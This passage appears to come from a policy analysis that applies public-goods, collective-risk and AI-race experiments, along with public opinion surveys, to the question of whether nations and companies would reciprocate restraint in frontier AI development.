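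The six students behaved as the moral-hazard objection predicts, but only when the others were already generous. Many more students responded to generosity by giving more. There was also little sign of students giving more to make up for others giving less. Even the conditional cooperators tended to give slightly less than the others, and only about 12% of the entries in their tables were higher than the others' average.

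Fischbacher and colleagues think this explains why contributions usually fall when people play the game repeatedly. Suppose one member never gives anything, and the other three start at 9 tokens and then match the average of what the others gave in the previous round. Each of the three sees two 9s and a zero, an average of 6, so they all drop to 6 and keep falling. The table compares this with what happens if one of the three keeps giving 9 whatever the others do.

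| Round | Each matcher's gift if all three match | Each matcher's gift if one member stays at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Eventually | 0 | 4.5 |

One member who keeps giving 9 tokens keeps the two matchers at half their original contribution. Compared with a round in which nobody gives anything, the steadfast member loses 1.8 tokens, each matcher gains 2.7 and the free-rider gains 7.2. If the steadfast member gave 12 tokens, the matchers would give more too, settling at 6. Real people would probably settle lower, because most don't match in full.

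A single free-rider also reduces others' contributions faster in a smaller group. With one free-rider among twenty members, exact matchers would reduce their contributions by only about 5% a round, compared with a third in the group of four. In a group of two, the matcher would stop contributing after one round. Frontier AI, with two leading states and a few leading companies, is closer to the small groups.

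The experiment is reasonable evidence that many people care about reciprocity, probably including some who run companies and governments. It is much weaker evidence of how strong that motive would be against the attraction of a lead in AI. The students earned about $21 each on average, and none of them could use a token to dominate the others permanently. On the other hand, states know who their partners are, deal with them for decades and can negotiate, which should make cooperation easier.

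### Paying to punish free-riders

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players see what the others had contributed and then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Players punished free-riders heavily, and more heavily the further their contributions fell below the group's standard. A purely selfish player would never do this, because it brings no material benefit. With this threat in place, groups could reach and maintain almost complete cooperation.

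This suggests that second-order free-riding may be less of an obstacle than economic theory implies. But a government can respond to a penalty with one of its own, and its people may want it to. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (2026) reports that a survey of 2,506 people in China found support for retaliating against new American tariffs or export sanctions even if this harmed China's economy. The survey was about trade, and people might react differently if China had broken a treaty it had signed. Even so, a penalty on Beijing may not produce compliance as readily as a fine does in a laboratory experiment.

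### When falling short hurts everyone

Every contribution does some good in the token game, but in a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed in 2008, contributions are useless unless the group reaches a target. As *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes it, six players started with €40 each and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group gave at least €120, the players kept whatever they hadn't given. If it gave less, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the version.

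Each player started with €40, and an equal share of the group's target was €20, so a player who contributed that share kept €20 if the group succeeded. A player who gave nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4 when the risk of losing everything was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. Contributing therefore made clear financial sense only at the highest risk. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that players gave more when the risk was higher, but that most groups narrowly missed the target. This was the worst result, because players had paid and could still lose the rest of their money. Even at 90% risk, only about half the groups succeeded.

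The rules of the game also show when covering for free-riders is worthwhile.

| Players who give nothing | What each of the others must give | What each of the others keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €20 | €20 |
| 1 | €24 | €16 |
| 2 | €30 | €10 |
| 3 | €40 | €0 |

At 90% risk, even players who gave nothing would keep only €4 on average if the group failed. The others therefore do better by covering for one or two free-riders than by letting the group fail, though covering for three is no longer worthwhile. A compliant party can thus have a selfish reason to make up for missing contributions, provided that enough others help. But each free-rider they cover for keeps the full €40, so everyone would rather be the free-rider, as in the game of Chicken.

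*Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) describes a later version of the game that was closer to international negotiations, with groups of 18 people divided into six "countries" of three. In Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), an elected representative decided for each country. The players tended to elect selfish representatives, who held their contributions down and left the fairer players to make up almost the whole deficit. Everyone gained from this, but the selfish representatives and their countries gained most.

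This experiment supports both sides of the argument about whether to cover others' shortfalls. Fair players did more than their share and this worked, but voters rewarded the representatives who took advantage of them. A government that announces it will always cover a shortfall should expect some of its partners to take advantage of that.

Unequal wealth can make the division of effort more unfair. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, the six players started with different sums, from €20 to €60, and the poorer ones bore an unfairly large part of the effort. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players who could share their feelings and expectations were better able to keep contributing when the group was behind, but committed free-riders ignored the messages. A dialogue between the US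 and China might similarly help officials who already want restraint without changing the minds of those who don't.

Milinski's game had six players, which is about the number of leading AI developers. But those players could see every contribution and knew exactly how much would keep them safe, whereas AI developers don't know everything the others are contributing or how much would be enough.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

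In 2012, Barrett, whose treaty model predicts small coalitions, and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether knowing where a dangerous threshold lies affects cooperation. Their *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* found that when people knew where the threshold was, the fear of crossing it made them almost certain to cooperate, even if they were unsure how bad the consequences would be. But when they were unsure where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed.

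An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten states are deciding whether to take AI development one step further. A step is worth $1 billion to the state that takes it, and a catastrophe would cost each state $50 billion. If everyone knows that 100 steps are safe and the 101st would cause the catastrophe, no state wants to take the 101st. This remains true if the loss to each state could be anywhere between $20 billion and $80 billion, because even $20 billion far exceeds the $1 billion gain.

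Now suppose the disastrous step is equally likely to be any of the 100 steps from 51 to 150. Each step in that range adds one percentage point to the risk. The state that takes it gains $1 billion and bears an expected loss of $0.5 billion, so it has a reason to continue. But the expected loss to all ten states together is $5 billion, so they are again in a prisoner's dilemma.

If researchers could narrow the range to 40 possible steps, each step would add 2.5 percentage points to the risk. A state taking one of those steps would then expect to lose $1.25 billion and would prefer to stop. Research that locates the danger even roughly can therefore make restraint worthwhile for a self-interested party.

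AI resembles the case in which cooperation collapsed. Nobody knows how much development is too much, or whether to measure it in compute, capabilities or something else, and there may be no single threshold. Pachocki's perplexity level is a forecast, not a known threshold. A treaty can set a precise limit, such as 10^24 operations, but a developer that goes slightly over it has little reason to expect a disaster, so the other parties would have to supply the deterrent themselves.

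Unlike players in a simple game, states can also pay for research to narrow the range. They can agree on warning signs, as Wagman proposes, to coordinate on before anyone knows where the danger lies.

### What voters think when other countries free-ride

Governments also answer to people at home, who may resent making sacrifices that other countries avoid. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain whether they approved of a carbon tax in their own country. Approval was 53% if the country would act alone and 59% if other major economies would introduce the tax too.

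Joint action also made people expect greater environmental benefits and a fairer distribution of costs. But when researchers told respondents that the tax would prevent only a few of the damaging consequences, it made almost no difference whether other countries joined. Voters may not care much who else contributes to a policy they expect to fail.

In a second experiment, which included Americans, support for a domestic policy fell by 17 percentage points when its monthly cost to households rose from the lowest level to a high one. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that voters care more about what a policy costs them than about whether other countries have one.

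In surveys in China and the United States, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2022), in *Domestic provision of global public goods*, found that people were more willing to support further action at home when they learned that other countries were cutting emissions. When other countries increased their emissions, people didn't always want their own country to do the same. Their answers depended on which country had increased its emissions and on how their own country had behaved before. This is mildly encouraging for a compliant party, because its example may win support abroad, and that support won't necessarily disappear if another party defects.

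Some political scientists doubt that free-riding explains much of climate politics. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do and of whether a treaty addresses free-riding. For example, the European Union and Japan ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, the year after President George W. Bush rejected it. Aklin and Mildenberger think the main conflict is within each country, between groups that would gain from climate policy and groups that would lose.

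Aklin and Mildenberger also point out that the two explanations often predict the same behaviour. A government that says it won't cut emissions until China does may be worried about free-riding, or it may be protecting its coal industry. Similarly, a government that cites China as a reason not to regulate AI may be responding to its own AI companies. If so, Chinese restraint would remove the government's stated reason, but the companies would still oppose regulation.

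Bechtel and colleagues' results are compatible with a weaker version of this argument, in which other countries' behaviour matters but domestic costs matter more. The argument probably applies less well to AI than to the climate. Governments fear that holding back on AI alone would give their rivals a decisive military advantage, and they don't usually fear this about cutting emissions alone.

### What the public wants from AI agreements

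The most relevant survey would ask people whether they'd support limits on AI if China or the United States broke them. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv come closest in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*. In 2024 they asked 45,135 people in six countries, including China and the United States, to choose between hypothetical agreements. The agreements differed in how many countries joined (40, 80, 120 or 160), who wrote them, how they would be enforced and what they covered, but not in whether China or the United States complied. People's strongest preference was for broad participation, but an agreement with many members would do little to limit AI if it left out the two leading powers.

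Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation. Their preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as strong. It was absent in the two countries that matter most, as Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. The Chinese preference for safety was also not statistically significant.

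Several polls suggest that many Americans would accept restraint even at some risk to their country's lead. In an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 74% favoured a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control, even though most respondents had found convincing the argument that such restraint could give enemies the upper hand.

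Support for working with other countries is weaker. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 55% of likely voters favoured international coordination with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it.

Distrust of China could weaken this support. In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a political advocacy group, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI. After considering the threat of Chinese leadership, 33% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, 14 points more than before. By contrast, in an older experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, most messages about an arms race hardly changed people's views. It's therefore unclear how long public support for restraint would last after news of a Chinese violation.

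Voters' opinions are an imperfect guide to what their governments will do. A single treaty rarely decides an election, officials know secrets that voters don't, and China's leaders don't face competitive national elections. Public opinion is probably a better guide to which policies a government could defend at home than to which ones it will choose.

### How rivals respond in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a situation closer to that of AI companies. It paired 338 people online, each playing a company in a race. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The leader won a prize but could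 lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds it had spent on unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. People's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, the strongest predictor was the opponent's previous move. If that move was unsafe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high. This association may not be causal, but it resembles the matching in the token game.

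A simple calculation shows how this kind of copying could affect a company considering restraint. Suppose a careful firm starts with safe development and its rival with unsafe development, and the rival then copies the careful firm's choice from the previous round. In the table, the careful firm either copies the rival too or stays safe for one extra round before copying.

| Round | If the careful firm copies at once | If it stays safe for one extra round |
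|---|---|---|
| 1 | Careful firm safe, rival unsafe | Careful firm safe, rival unsafe |
| 2 | Careful firm unsafe, rival safe | Both safe |
| 3 | Careful firm safe, rival unsafe | Both safe |
| 4 | Careful firm unsafe, rival safe | Both safe |

If each firm immediately copies the other's last move, they take turns being unsafe for the rest of the race. If the careful firm instead holds back for one extra round, both end up developing safely, and the careful firm loses half a step of progress and some immediate income. If the rival is unsafe whatever happens, the careful firm falls another half step behind in every round it waits. A limited delay, such as Anthropic's six weeks, can therefore show a company which kind of rival it has with fairly little loss, provided that it can see how the rival responds and can tolerate losing some of its lead.

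Some analysts think China won't reciprocate American restraint. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China is behind in AI models and hardware and gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. NIPP offers no evidence of how Beijing would respond to American restraint, but its argument fits the finding that players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

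The researchers also built a computer model in which players tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more. When the maximum risk is 10%, players who are always unsafe do best. At 60%, those who do best start unsafe and then copy their opponent, and at 90% they start safe and then copy. In the model, restraint therefore spreads by example only when unsafe play is dangerous enough to the player who chooses it. The model leaves out the danger to everyone else, which is the main concern with frontier AI. It also assumes a large population that learns by imitation, but frontier developers are few, plan ahead, and can't learn from a series of past catastrophes.

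The Anh Han, one of the researchers behind that experiment, also modelled safety pledges with colleagues in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022). Firms in the model can choose whether to make a binding promise to develop AI safely, and only those that break it face a penalty. In the model, this works better than penalising every firm that takes risks, which can suppress useful innovation when the danger is low. Under such a scheme, Mistral would face a penalty for missing its Seoul deadline, but DeepSeek would not because it never signed. The result depends on firms being willing to sign and on someone being able to detect and punish broken promises, and the Seoul commitments include no penalties.
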